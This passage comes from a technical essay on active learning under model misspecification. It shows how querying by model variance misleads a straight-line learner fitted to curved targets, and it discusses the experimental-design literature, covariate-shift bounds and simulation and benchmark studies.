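which increases with $|x|$ over the whole interval as long as $n$ is at most $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, that is eight labels. Up to that point, the variance ranks every input correctly in spite of the wrong model class. As labels accumulate, the reversed region grows outward from the centre until it covers nearly the whole interval.

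The shape of the variance in this example has little to do with Bayesian inference. Take any collection of straight lines, with intercepts and slopes that vary in any way at all. The variance of their predictions at $x$ is

$$\text{Var}(a) + 2x\,\text{Cov}(a,b) + x^2\,\text{Var}(b),$$

where $a$ is the intercept and $b$ the slope. This is a quadratic in $x$ that cannot curve downward, so on any interval it is largest at one of the two ends. No way of choosing the spread of lines, including the posterior that stays finite, can make the model variance peak in the middle, where the error peaks if the labels are at the ends.

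*When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026) makes a related point about scientists who fit several simulators to the same data and treat the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. If all the simulators share a misfit, it shifts each answer. The average shift biases the mean answer but does not affect the spread, which reflects only the differences between the shifts. The paper proposes estimating the misfit directly by holding the parameters of interest at their best-fit values, refitting the suspect component in a more flexible form, and calculating how far the change could have moved the parameters.

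### Estimating the noise from the data

Few practitioners fix the noise variance in advance. If the learner estimates it from the residuals (the gaps between the labels and the fitted line), misfit enlarges the estimate, so the labels do influence the predictive variance.

In the parabola example with evenly spread labels, the squared misfit averages $4\beta^2/45$, or about $0.089\beta^2$. With many labels, the estimated noise variance is therefore close to $\sigma^2 + 0.089\beta^2$. Using this estimate in place of $\sigma^2$ multiplies the model variance by the same factor at every input, so the ranking of inputs does not change. The model variance still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

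The total predictive variance does better, because its noise part does not shrink. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and 100 labels, the predictive variance is 0.100 at the centre, 0.101 at $x = 0.58$ and 0.103 at the ends. The expected squared errors against a fresh label at the same points are about 0.12, 0.01 and 0.45. The two are close when averaged over the interval, so the learner would look well calibrated overall. But the predictive variance is almost flat, so it barely indicates where the error is large.

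With labels only at the two ends, even the average is wrong. The line passes through the mean label at each end, so the residuals contain no misfit and the estimated noise variance stays near 0.01, although the squared bias at the centre is 1. Any method that relies on residuals has this limitation, because residuals exist only at labelled points.

A learner can also let its noise estimate vary with the input. The estimate then rises where the model fits badly, if there are labels nearby, but the learner reports the misfit as noise. *JUCAL* (2026) describes this for ensembles, groups of models trained on the same problem. If the models are too simple, such as linear models on a highly non-linear problem, a typical ensemble counts their shared error as randomness in the labels. A selection rule that ignores the noise part of the variance, because more labels cannot reduce it, would then avoid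 the inputs where the model is wrong.

### What a misspecified posterior concentrates on

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that when the model class does not contain the truth, and under conditions on the prior and the size of the class, the posterior concentrates near the member of the class with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For regression with normal noise, this member is the function $f^*$ that minimises the average squared distance to $f$ over the distribution of the sampled inputs.

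A wrong assumption about the shape of the noise is much less harmful. If the class contains $f$ and the errors have mean zero and moderate tails, the posterior concentrates near $f$ even when the errors are not normal.

If the laboratory samples inputs at random from the test distribution, the posterior converges to the best-in-class function $\bar f$, because that distribution defines $\bar f$. If the laboratory selects its inputs, the posterior generally converges to a different function. In the parabola example with a uniform test distribution, $\bar f$ is the flat line at $\beta/3$. Evenly spread labels lead the posterior to that line, while labels at the ends lead it to the flat line at $\beta$. The posterior variance shrinks at the rate $1/n$ in both cases.

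The posterior covariance can differ greatly from the sandwich covariance. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of a learner that estimates a mean and assumes a noise variance of 1. If the true variance is 4, the learner's 95% credible interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. This coverage approaches 0 as the true variance grows and 1 as it shrinks.

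Misfit has a similar effect when the inputs are random, because the fitted line then depends on which part of the curve the sample covers. In the parabola example with $\beta = 1$, a known noise variance of 0.01 and 100 uniformly drawn inputs, the learner's model variance at the centre is 0.0001, but the variance of the line's height there across samples is about 0.001. Both are much smaller than the squared bias of 0.111.

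Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, attribute the posterior's concentration to Bayesian updating, which scores each function separately against the data and averages the scores. With enough data, the single best function gets all the weight, even if no function in the class describes the data well. In their example, each label comes from one of two curves, chosen at random. The ordinary posterior concentrates on a function between the two curves, where there may be few labels.

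Their alternative mixes the predictions of all the functions, then scores the mixture. In the example, it keeps both curves. Earlier work on this kind of posterior showed that, in large samples, it predicts as well as the Bayesian one if the model is right, and strictly better under non-trivial misspecification. When straight lines are fitted to a parabola, it could keep a spread of lines where the Bayesian posterior collapses to a single line. But the variance of their predictions would still be an upward-curving quadratic, largest at an end of the interval.

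### Whether bias belongs to epistemic uncertainty

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and compute it as model variance. Under misspecification, model variance no longer matches that definition, and researchers disagree about whether to keep the definition or the computation.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) keep the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation from the true distribution of labels, which includes bias. They divide the bias into approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best member of the model class, and estimation bias, the systematic gap between that best member and what the learner produces on average. Current estimators include neither, so Jiménez et al. call them "fundamentally incomplete". Enlarging the class does not remove the problem, because a large neural network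 may have almost no approximation error, but the regularisation it needs to learn from finite data still introduces estimation bias.

They recommend assessing bias separately on held-out data and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. For the straight line with a vague prior and known noise, the model variance is a lower bound on the expected squared error, which equals that variance plus a squared bias. With an informative prior, the variance can exceed the expected squared error. In the earlier one-parameter example with $\theta = 0$, the learner's variance was 0.5 and its expected squared error was 0.25.

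Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, reach a similar position from physics, where researchers separate statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. They classify model bias as systematic because it persists with infinite data, and as epistemic because better modelling could reduce it.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), which uses uncertainty to decide which stored experiences a learning agent should replay, points out a problem with calling the whole excess error epistemic. Many authors regard epistemic uncertainty as fully reducible, but for a fixed model class the error cannot fall below that of the best function in the class. The paper adds that this may not matter in practice because the ranking of the inputs stays the same. That is true if misspecification adds the same constant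 to the error everywhere, but in the parabola example the added error varies with $x$, which changes the ranking.

A third option is to measure misspecification separately. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes using the difference between the uncertainty of the best model in the class and the uncertainty of reality. This gap is zero if the class contains the truth, so a non-zero gap proves misspecification. However, the gap can also be zero when the class is misspecified, as the parabola shows. If the learner may choose its noise variance, the best straight-line model has a variance of $\sigma^2 + 0.089\beta^2$ where reality has $\sigma^2$, so the gap is positive. If the noise variance is fixed at the correct $\sigma^2$, the gap is zero even though a straight line still can't fit the parabola.

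In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) answers Jiménez and colleagues with an impossibility theorem for binary classification. The learner gives each input a distribution over the probability of a positive label. Hoarau calls the learner epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of positive labels equals that distribution's mean. The expected squared error of predictions drawn from the distribution, measured against that share, is the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the share. The learner is therefore epistemically calibrated exactly when the variance equals the expected squared error.

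According to the theorem, the spread of such a learner's distribution carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. A calibrated learner therefore cannot encode bias in its spread. Hoarau presents this as complementary to the incompleteness claim, arguing that epistemic uncertainty cannot be estimated globally but a calibrated learner can be trusted locally.

The two positions are compatible because one measures error against each input's true probability and the other against the share of positives among inputs with the same prediction. Suppose a learner gives two inputs the same distribution, split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and their true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The share of positives in the pair is 0.5, so the learner is epistemically calibrated, and its variance of 0.01 matches its expected squared error around that share. Measured against the true probability,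 its expected squared error is 0.17 at each input. Jiménez and colleagues count the 0.16 difference as epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't appear in Hoarau's criterion, which averages over the two inputs. "Local" trust therefore applies to groups of inputs with identical predictions, not to single inputs.

The criterion flags the straight-line model if we extend its reasoning to regression. With evenly spread labels, the average prediction is $\beta/3$ at every input, while both the variance and the true value rise with $|x|$. The variance therefore gives information about the label that the mean does not, which the theorem rules out for a calibrated learner. Hoarau's experiments also show that calibration depends on the model class. Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data where a linear boundary is optimal,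 but on image data it was the second worst of the methods that the theory covers. Testing for miscalibration takes many labels, because the test groups inputs by the joint predictions of all the sampled models and most groups are empty in small samples.

A laboratory choosing what to label mainly needs to know whether labels can reduce the missing part of the error. Haußmann and colleagues say that only a larger or better class can reduce model bias. This is true of the error of the best-in-class function, but the choice of inputs to label can change the bias of the fitted line. At the centre of the parabola, spreading the labels evenly instead of placing them at the ends cuts the squared bias from $\beta^2$ to $\beta^2/9$ with no change in the class. A learner that selects its own inputs can therefore lower or raise this part of its error.

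## How querying by variance changes the fitted model

A misspecified learner that selects its own inputs generally converges to the function closest to $f$ over its *query distribution* (the distribution of the inputs it labelled), rather than to the best-in-class function. This happens because least squares weights every label equally, so regions with more labels have more influence on the fit.

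Covariate shift between the query distribution and the test distribution is harmless in the long run if the class contains $f$. Under any query distribution, $f$ minimizes the expected squared error, so the fit still approaches $f$ as long as the queries determine all the parameters. For a straight line, two distinct inputs are enough. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) contrasts this case with misspecification, where the function that best fits the labelled inputs may predict poorly on the test inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood is minimax optimal under covariate shift for parametric models that contain the truth, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee. When the noise is Gaussian, maximum likelihood is the same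 as least squares.

When the model class is correct, the shift in training inputs caused by querying by variance can help. Suppose the truth is a straight line on the interval from $-1$ to 1 and the test distribution is uniform. Then $n$ labels split between the two ends give a test error of $4\sigma^2/(3n)$, while $n$ evenly spread labels give $2\sigma^2/n$. The learner that queries the ends therefore needs two thirds as many labels for the same error.

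### Queries at the two ends of the interval

Now let the truth be the parabola $f(x) = \beta x^2$, while the interval, the test distribution and the straight-line learner stay the same. The model variance of a fitted line is always largest at one end of the interval. Labelling a point at one end moves the mean of the labelled inputs toward that end, which makes the variance larger at the other. Uncertainty sampling therefore alternates between $-1$ and 1. If the learner starts with five evenly spaced labels and makes 20 queries, the average squared input $m$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

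Choosing queries to reduce the average variance does not avoid the problem. As Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, points out, placing half the labels at each end also minimises the variance averaged over the interval. Wiens gives the expected error for any symmetric set of labelled inputs, which in terms of the test error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{3m}\Big) + \beta^2\Big[\big(m-\tfrac13\big)^2+\tfrac{4}{45}\Big].$$

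The variance term on the left falls as $m$ grows. The bias term on the right is smallest at $m = 1/3$, the value for evenly spread labels, but $4\beta^2/45$ remains there because no straight line can remove it.

With labels at the ends, $m = 1$ and the bias term is $8\beta^2/15$, six times its value for evenly spread labels. The two test errors are

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{3n}+\frac{8\beta^2}{15}\ \text{ (ends)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{4\beta^2}{45}\ \text{ (evenly spread)}.$$

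Querying the ends of the interval gives lower error than spreading labels evenly only while $n$ is below $1.5\,\sigma^2/\beta^2$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the crossover is at 150 labels. For $\sigma = \beta = 1$, it comes before the second label. Labels drawn at random from the interval do slightly worse than evenly spread ones, so comparing against them moves the first crossover from 150 to about 155.

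Uncertainty sampling can help even when the variance ranks inputs incorrectly. In the earlier case of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the variance ranks all inputs correctly only up to 8 labels at the ends, but the crossover is at 24 labels. After 20 labels at the ends, the expected squared error is 0.45 at the centre, where the model variance is lowest, and 0.40 at the ends, where it is highest. The test error is still lower than with 20 evenly spread labels (0.400 compared with 0.422), because the early labels at the ends reduced the variance so much.

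Even with that lead, the learner can choose a poor next query. A twenty-first label would lower the test error to 0.375 if placed at the centre, but only to 0.388 if placed at an end. A wrong ranking therefore makes the learner choose worse inputs from that point on, even while its total error stays below that of evenly spread labels.

### Where the labels should go

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, analysed the same case, a straight line fitted to a quadratic truth, with the experimenter choosing where to measure. Most earlier work had treated sampling variation as the only source of error. Box and Draper assumed that the fitted model is always wrong to some extent, and looked for the inputs that minimise the sum of variance and squared bias over the region of interest.

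They described a set of inputs by its spread, the root-mean-square distance from the centre ($\sqrt m$ in the notation above). The spread is 1 when the labels are at the two ends and 0.58 when they are evenly distributed. The best spread depends only on $\beta\sqrt n/\sigma$, the size of the curvature relative to the sampling error. The last column of the table converts their values into numbers of labels.

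| Contributions to the error | Best spread | $\beta\sqrt n/\sigma$ | Labels if $\sigma=1$, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | unbounded | 0 | – |
| Variance four times bias | 0.72 | 1.82 | about 330 |
| Variance and bias equal | 0.62 | 4.49 | about 2,000 |
| Bias only | 0.58 | unbounded | – |

Even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best spread is much closer to 0.58 than to 1. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore the variance. They regarded equal contributions as typical, reasoning that experimenters choose a model flexible enough to keep the bias no larger than the sampling error, but they admitted that this notion is imprecise and that real cases would often differ. Variance does dominate when there are few labels or the noise is heavy. If the learner cannot query outside the interval,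 the best symmetric placement is at the ends for up to $\sigma^2/4\beta^2$ labels, which is 25 for $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, found a similar pattern with more inputs. They treated the missing coefficients as random, with a variance equal to $\gamma$ times the noise variance. Suppose we fit a plane in two inputs using four labels at the corners of a square, and the region of interest is a circle of radius 1. The corners should lie 0.79 from the centre if $\gamma = 1$, and outside the circle only if $\gamma$ is below a quarter.

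The best spread is unbounded in the variance-only case because Box and Draper allowed measurements outside the region of interest. This matters for active learning when the pool is wider than the test distribution, for example if the concrete laboratory could mix recipes that no customer orders. If the pool runs from $-2$ to 2 while the test inputs still lie between $-1$ and 1, uncertainty sampling queries $\pm 2$. Querying there instead of at $\pm 1$ reduces the variance term by 19% but raises the bias term from $0.53\beta^2$ to $13.5\beta^2$.

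Box and Draper also proved that when the learner fits a polynomial and the truth is a polynomial of higher degree, the average squared bias is smallest if the labelled inputs have the same moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) as a uniform distribution over the region, up to the sum of the two degrees. Inputs drawn at random from a uniform test distribution match those moments approximately, without any knowledge of $f$. Random sampling is therefore close to the best choice once bias dominates, which makes it a strong baseline for active learning.

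### Misfit that the labels cannot reveal

A learner might hope to notice the curvature in its own data and change its queries. The usual check is a *lack-of-fit test*, which compares the residuals with the noise variance and rejects the model if the residuals are too large. For symmetric inputs, the curvature of the parabola adds

$$n\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x^2)$$

to the expected sum of squared residuals, where $\mathrm{Var}(x^2)$ is the variance of the squared inputs in the labelled set. Labels at the two ends all have $x^2 = 1$, so this variance is zero and the test cannot detect the curvature with any number of labels. For evenly spread labels it is $4/45$. The largest possible value on the interval is $1/4$, with half the labels at the centre and a quarter at each end.

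Higher-degree polynomials have the same problem. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal Designs Which Are Efficient for Lack of Fit Tests*, note that the classical variance-optimal designs for a polynomial with $k$ coefficients use only $k$ distinct inputs. Such a polynomial can pass exactly through the mean label at each of the $k$ inputs, so the residuals contain only noise.

Bischoff and Miller's remedy is to spread a fraction $r$ of the labels evenly over the interval and place the rest where they reduce the variance most. For a straight line, the rest go to the two ends. The fraction $r$ equals the efficiency of the lack-of-fit test relative to the best design for that test, which spreads all the labels evenly. If the test rejects the model, they do not use the data to estimate its coefficients.

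This mixture can also have a lower test error than either placement alone. The table gives the test error for $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with $r = 1/2$ in the last column.

| Labels | All at the ends | Evenly spread | Half evenly spread, half at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0587 | 0.0809 | 0.0620 |
| 150 | 0.0142 | 0.0142 | 0.0120 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0029 | 0.0035 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

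But a test for curvature needs many labels. Suppose the learner fits a parabola to evenly spread labels and rejects the straight line when the estimated curvature is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the truth is a straight line, the test rejects it 5% of the time. When the truth is curved, the test still rejects the straight line only 6.5% of the time at the crossover of 150 labels. It needs about 8,800 labels to detect the curvature 80% of the time, or about 5,000 with the half-and-half mixture. With 8,800 labels, querying only the ends gives five times the test error of spreading them evenly. So over a wide range of sample sizes, querying by variance does substantial harm before even well-placed labels could reliably show that the model class is wrong.

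Detecting curvature and fitting the line well can also require different inputs. Box and Draper found that, for a fixed spread, a test for a quadratic truth is most sensitive when all but two of the labels are at the centre and the other two are far out, one on each side. They advised against this arrangement because it relies on the truth being exactly quadratic. If the truth also had a cubic term, the two distant labels could bias the line.

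### How large the error can become

The factor of six is specific to the parabola. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, calculated the worst case for a straight line fitted on 40 evenly spaced inputs, over all misfits of a given total size. Placing the labels at the two ends gives a worst-case squared bias of 20, compared with 1 for evenly spread labels, and lowers the variance only from 80 to about 54.

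The factor of 20 comes from true functions that are almost straight except at the two ends. For example, the true values at both ends may lie slightly above a line that fits the other 38 inputs. A learner that labels only the ends then fits its line through those two high values and is wrong at all 38 other inputs, while the best line is wrong mainly at the ends.

Wiens also proved that the set of inputs with the lowest variance under any given ceiling on worst-case bias minimises a weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias, so an experimenter only has to choose the weight. A variance-optimal design places repeated labels at a few inputs. In the 2015 chapter, Wiens recommended a simple approximation that spreads those labels into clusters around these inputs.

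Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for any model class. If some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input, the least-squares fit with unlimited labels has a test error of at most $C\varepsilon^2$. Here $C$ is the largest *density ratio*, the number of times more likely an input is under the test distribution than under the query distribution. The bound holds because the fit's average squared error over the queried inputs is at most $\varepsilon^2$ (otherwise the function within $\varepsilon$ would fit better), and moving to the test distribution multiplies the weight of any region by at most $C$.

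Amortila and colleagues also showed that least squares can reach this bound. Suppose a class has two functions. One misses $f$ by 0.1 at every input. The other is exact except in a region that holds 4% of the queries, where it misses by 0.499. Their average squared errors over the queried inputs are 0.0100 and 0.00996, so least squares selects the second function even with unlimited labels. If all the test inputs lie in that region, the density ratio is 25 and the test error is 0.249, although the first function has a test error of only 0.01. Tang, Sloman and Kaski include a separate term for this interaction between misfit and the choice of inputs in their decomposition of the error.

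For straight lines and the parabola, the bound is loose. A flat line at $\beta/2$ is within $\beta/2$ of the parabola everywhere, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25\beta^2$. If half of the labels are at the ends and half are random, the density ratio is 2 and the bound is $0.5\beta^2$, but the error that remains with unlimited labels is $0.2\beta^2$. If all the labels are at the ends, the density ratio and the bound are both infinite, but the actual error is $0.53\beta^2$. The bound is loose because a straight line, unlike the second function in the example, cannot be exact at most inputs and badly wrong in one small region. More flexible classes can come closer to the bound. In any class, drawing a share $p$ of the labels from the test distribution keeps the density ratio at or below $1/p$.

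The bound applies to least squares, and another fitting method can avoid the factor $C$. Amortila and colleagues proposed *disagreement-based regression*, which compares each pair of functions only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold of about $3\varepsilon$. In the two-function example, that leaves only the region with 4% of the queries, where the function that misses by 0.1 clearly fits better. With unlimited labels, the method's test error is at most $17\varepsilon^2$, whatever the density ratio. However, it does not appear to be computationally tractable in general, so a laboratory could not simply use it in place of least squares.

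Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, bounded the largest error at any input, for models that are linear in $d$ features. They labelled inputs according to a design that nearly minimises the largest model variance. If some linear function is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, and the labels have no noise, the fitted function is within

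$$\varepsilon\,(1+\sqrt{2d})$$

of $f$ at every input. The fitted value at any input is a weighted sum of the labels, so the misfit at the labelled inputs enters with the same weights. Under such a design, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $\sqrt{2d}$. For a line with labels at the two ends, the weights at $x$ are $(1-x)/2$ and $(1+x)/2$, which add up to 1. The largest error is then at most $2\varepsilon$, and for the parabola it is exactly that, $\beta$ at the centre. With 100 features the general bound is about $15\varepsilon$.

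Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, where the learner draws its inputs at random and is judged by its average error on the same distribution. That error is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, so the number of features does not multiply the misfit. The comparison does not prove that random sampling is better in high dimensions, because the earlier result concerns the largest error and this one concerns the average. Random sampling can leave large errors at rare inputs, so a guarantee on the average error would be of little use to a learner that needs to be accurate at every input.

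### Simulations with more and less misfit

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* tested these effects in simulation. The true function was a random quadratic on inputs from 0 to 100, with noise of standard deviation 100, and the learner fitted a polynomial of degree one, two or three. At each of 100 steps, the learner chose the input expected to give the most information about the parameters, which for these models is the input with the largest model variance. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated experiments and scored each fit by the negative log-likelihood of 100 new labels from the test distribution, where lower is better.

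With a model of degree two or three, which can represent the truth, querying by variance lowered the score faster than random sampling, and both approached the same value. With a straight line, querying by variance predicted worse than random sampling. A typical curve in these simulations departed from a line by a few times the noise. In the parabola example, a departure that large would put the crossover before the first label. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about mild misspecification, where querying by variance can outperform random sampling for many labels. Earlier work by Sugiyama, which the paper cites, found active learning robust to slight misspecification.

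The workshop version of *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* also tested whether more misspecification causes more harm. It measured harm as the proportion by which the learner's score exceeded that of the best straight line, and found a correlation of 0.95 between harm and the degree of misspecification. The researchers had expected a badly wrong model to choose worse inputs. But the choice of inputs in a linear model does not depend on the labels, so the learner queried by the same rule however curved the true function was. The same unrepresentative inputs did more damage when the curvature was larger. In the parabola example, labels at the ends add $4\beta^2/9$ to the bias term, and this amount is always five times the misfit of the best line.

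The pattern also appeared in a simulated study of how people choose between gambles. The learner assumed that people maximise expected utility, the standard economic model of rational choice. When the simulated people did so, querying the most informative of 200 gambles worked better than querying at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices more accurately, querying the most informative gambles led to systematically worse predictions than querying random ones. More misspecification generally meant more harm, but the relationship was weaker than for polynomials.

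In both settings, the penalty for querying by variance was smaller when the learner assumed more noise. For the straight line, the penalty disappeared when the researchers raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 and left the true noise unchanged. Assuming more noise could help by making the predictions more spread out or by changing which inputs the learner queries. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted the model with the higher assumed noise to inputs chosen under the original assumption. The penalty fell by nearly the same amount, so the change in queries explained almost none of the drop.

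The paper's explanation is that more dispersed predictions overlap more with the true distribution, which lowers the measured misspecification. The largest misspecification over the simulated truths did fall, from 4.44 to 1.85. But overstating the noise standard deviation tenfold alone adds 1.81 to the measure, even when the line fits perfectly. The extra noise therefore raises the measure for every truth that started below about 1.83. Only the part due to curvature falls in every case. It shrinks to a hundredth of its size because the log-likelihood divides each squared error by twice the assumed noise variance, which is now a hundred times larger.

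With a vague prior, the fitted line is the least-squares line whatever noise variance the learner assumes, so for the same queries the squared test error does not change. With an informative prior, assuming more noise moves the line toward the prior mean, which reduces the error only if the prior mean is close to the truth. Assuming more noise mainly improves the log-likelihood, by making the learner less confident in its wrong predictions.

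## Experiments with simple models against random sampling

Rahmati and colleagues tested how the model class affects data selection by fitting several classes to the same targets. Their first two examples both use a Bayesian quadratic model and a noise variance of 1. When the true function is quadratic, uncertainty sampling reaches a lower error than random sampling. When they add $\cos(2\pi x)$ to that quadratic, the model cannot fit the cosine term, so bias dominates its error and random sampling does better.

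The harm from uncertainty sampling depends on where the labels fall on the wave. Suppose the inputs run from −2 to 2. Choosing points where a quadratic's model variance is highest puts the early labels close to −2, 0 and 2, where the cosine equals 1. The fitted curve is then about 1 too high, and its average squared error is about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the best quadratic. A sine wave of the same size is zero at −2, 0 and 2. The curve fitted to those labels would be close to the best quadratic, so uncertainty sampling would do little harm even though the model class is just as wrong.

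### Polynomials of order one to five

The main experiment uses 100 cubic polynomials on the interval from −2 to 2, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The pool holds 200 evenly spaced inputs, and the labels have noise variance 1. Each run starts with one label at a random input and continues until every input in the pool has a label. The learner is a Bayesian polynomial of order one to five, scored by its mean squared error on the noisy labels of 500 held-out inputs.

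Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than random sampling with models of order one and two, which cannot represent a cubic, but it did better with models of order three, four and five. At the very beginning, uncertainty sampling was ahead with all five models, and its error fell much more sharply than that of random sampling. It lost this lead with the models of order one and two as labels accumulated.

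Rahmati and colleagues also split each model's error into bias and variance. For orders one and two, the bias is large and the variance is much smaller than the error. From order three upward, the variance follows the error closely, which they conclude is why uncertainty sampling works for those models.

These plots compare the sizes of the error and the variance, but selection needs only the ranking of candidate points. For orders four and five, the mismatched prior described earlier makes the error differ from the value that the matched theory predicts. Uncertainty sampling still beat random sampling with both models, so it does not need the variance to match the error. It also led early on with orders one and two, which shows that it can help for a while even when the model class is wrong.

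### The early lead and the end of the pool

The earlier crossover between variance and bias explains such a lead when the target is nearly straight, but most of these cubics are far from straight. When a line is fitted to evenly spread labels from a target with a quadratic coefficient of 1 on this interval, the crossover comes before the second label.

Randomly chosen inputs, though, are not evenly spread, and this matters most when there are few labels. Two random inputs from the interval lie within 0.5 of each other 23% of the time, and labels that close together give little information about the slope. Querying by variance puts the second label at whichever end is farther from the first, so the two are always at least 2 apart. Part of the early lead is therefore probably due to unlucky random draws.

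Active learning later falls behind random sampling because a line's model variance is largest at the ends, so the learner labels the outermost inputs first and works inward. For a line with a vague prior, least squares gives an average squared error against the true cubics, over the 100 random functions, of about 10 after 20 labels, 7 after 50 and 4 after 100. With random sampling, the error is close to 3 at all of these points. These figures leave out the noise variance of 1 that scoring against noisy labels adds.

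By the same measure, both methods end at 2.9 after 200 labels, because by then both have labelled every input in the pool. They would also match in any experiment that runs until the pool is empty. The harm is greatest while only a small part of the pool is labelled, which is usual when labels are expensive. A laboratory with 20,000 candidate mixes and money for 100 tests would never reach the point where the two methods give the same result.

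### Gaussian processes and two real data sets

Rahmati and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gaussian processes, using the same cubics and starting labels. The *kernel* of a Gaussian process sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related, and so determines which functions the process can represent. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than random sampling with a linear kernel, but better with a Matérn kernel, which allows curves of almost any shape.

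The linear-kernel result adds little evidence because a Gaussian process with a linear kernel is the same model as Bayesian linear regression, so it repeats the order-one experiment. The Matérn-kernel result is more informative because it shows that the learner does not have to be a polynomial to benefit from active learning on polynomial targets.

They then used two real data sets, again with Gaussian processes. The first is Concrete Compressive Strength, from which they drew 600 examples and held out a quarter for testing. With a linear kernel, selecting mixes by variance gave worse predictions than selecting them at random. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which represents smooth curves, selecting by variance gave better predictions. On the second data set, Facebook Metrics, selecting by variance beat random selection even with a linear kernel, and they tested no richer model.

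For real data, the true function is unknown, so we can't check directly whether the model class contains it. Rahmati and colleagues attribute the success on Facebook Metrics to a relationship simple enough for a linear model. This reasoning is circular, because the success is also the evidence that the relationship is simple. A separate test would be to train models with the linear and RBF kernels on all the available labels and compare their held-out errors. If the linear kernel did as well as the RBF kernel, the linear class would be close to adequate, regardless of how the selection rule had performed.

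### Separating capacity from fit

In the polynomial experiment, the models that could not represent the target also had the fewest parameters. Uncertainty sampling may therefore need a model class that contains the target, or it may need a flexible one. The two opening examples favour the first explanation, because the learner is a quadratic in both and only the target changes. The linear kernel result on Facebook Metrics also supports it, but that is only one data set.

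The experiments do not include a flexible model that is still wrong, such as a fifth-order polynomial fitted to a function with a sudden step. This case matters in practice because people who worry about misspecification usually choose a larger model. The experiments also do not vary how wrong a model is. The best straight line has an average squared error of 2.9 on these cubics, almost three times the noise variance, so the results provide little evidence about models that are only slightly wrong.

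The synthetic targets have a single input, which makes the effect of querying by variance easy to follow. With eight inputs, as in the concrete data, a pool has many more extreme points in many more directions. The concrete result shows only that a similar failure can occur there, and the cubic experiments cannot show whether the harm is larger or smaller than with one input.

Tang and colleagues studied a nonlinear model with a different kind of misspecification. The task was to locate two signal sources from 30 measurements of total signal strength. The learner assumed sources 2.5 times as strong as the real ones and a background signal a quarter of the real level. When it queried the most informative locations, its prediction error rose slightly as the labels accumulated, even though its queries became more similar to the test distribution. The amount of covariate shift alone therefore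 does not determine the harm.

### Regression benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on real regression data have had mixed results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) tested several uncertainty scores on six tabular data sets, with targets such as the output of a power plant and the popularity of online news. Each run began with about 200 labels. Selecting by uncertainty improved on random sampling in most settings.

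*When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) reports that, for predicting the formation energy of materials, random selection did as well as or better than labelling the most uncertain materials over five random seeds. The models were random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and they had to generalise to materials unlike those in their original training data. The paper's explanation is that the uncertainty estimates did not reflect the information the models lacked. The result does not show whether this mismatch came from a wrong model class or a poor estimate of uncertainty.

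*Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 selection rules on 18 data sets. The learner was ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and each result is an average over 100 runs. The rules included random sampling and uncertainty sampling with the exact variance of the ridge estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues report errors relative to iGS, a rule that prefers candidates far from the labelled examples in both their inputs and their predicted outputs. On the three Burbidge data sets, which are simulated problems with one input, uncertainty sampling had cumulative errors more than 1.4 times those of iGS. The model is correct in one data set and misspecified in another, and the third has low noise. They attribute the failures to noise and do not mention the model class.

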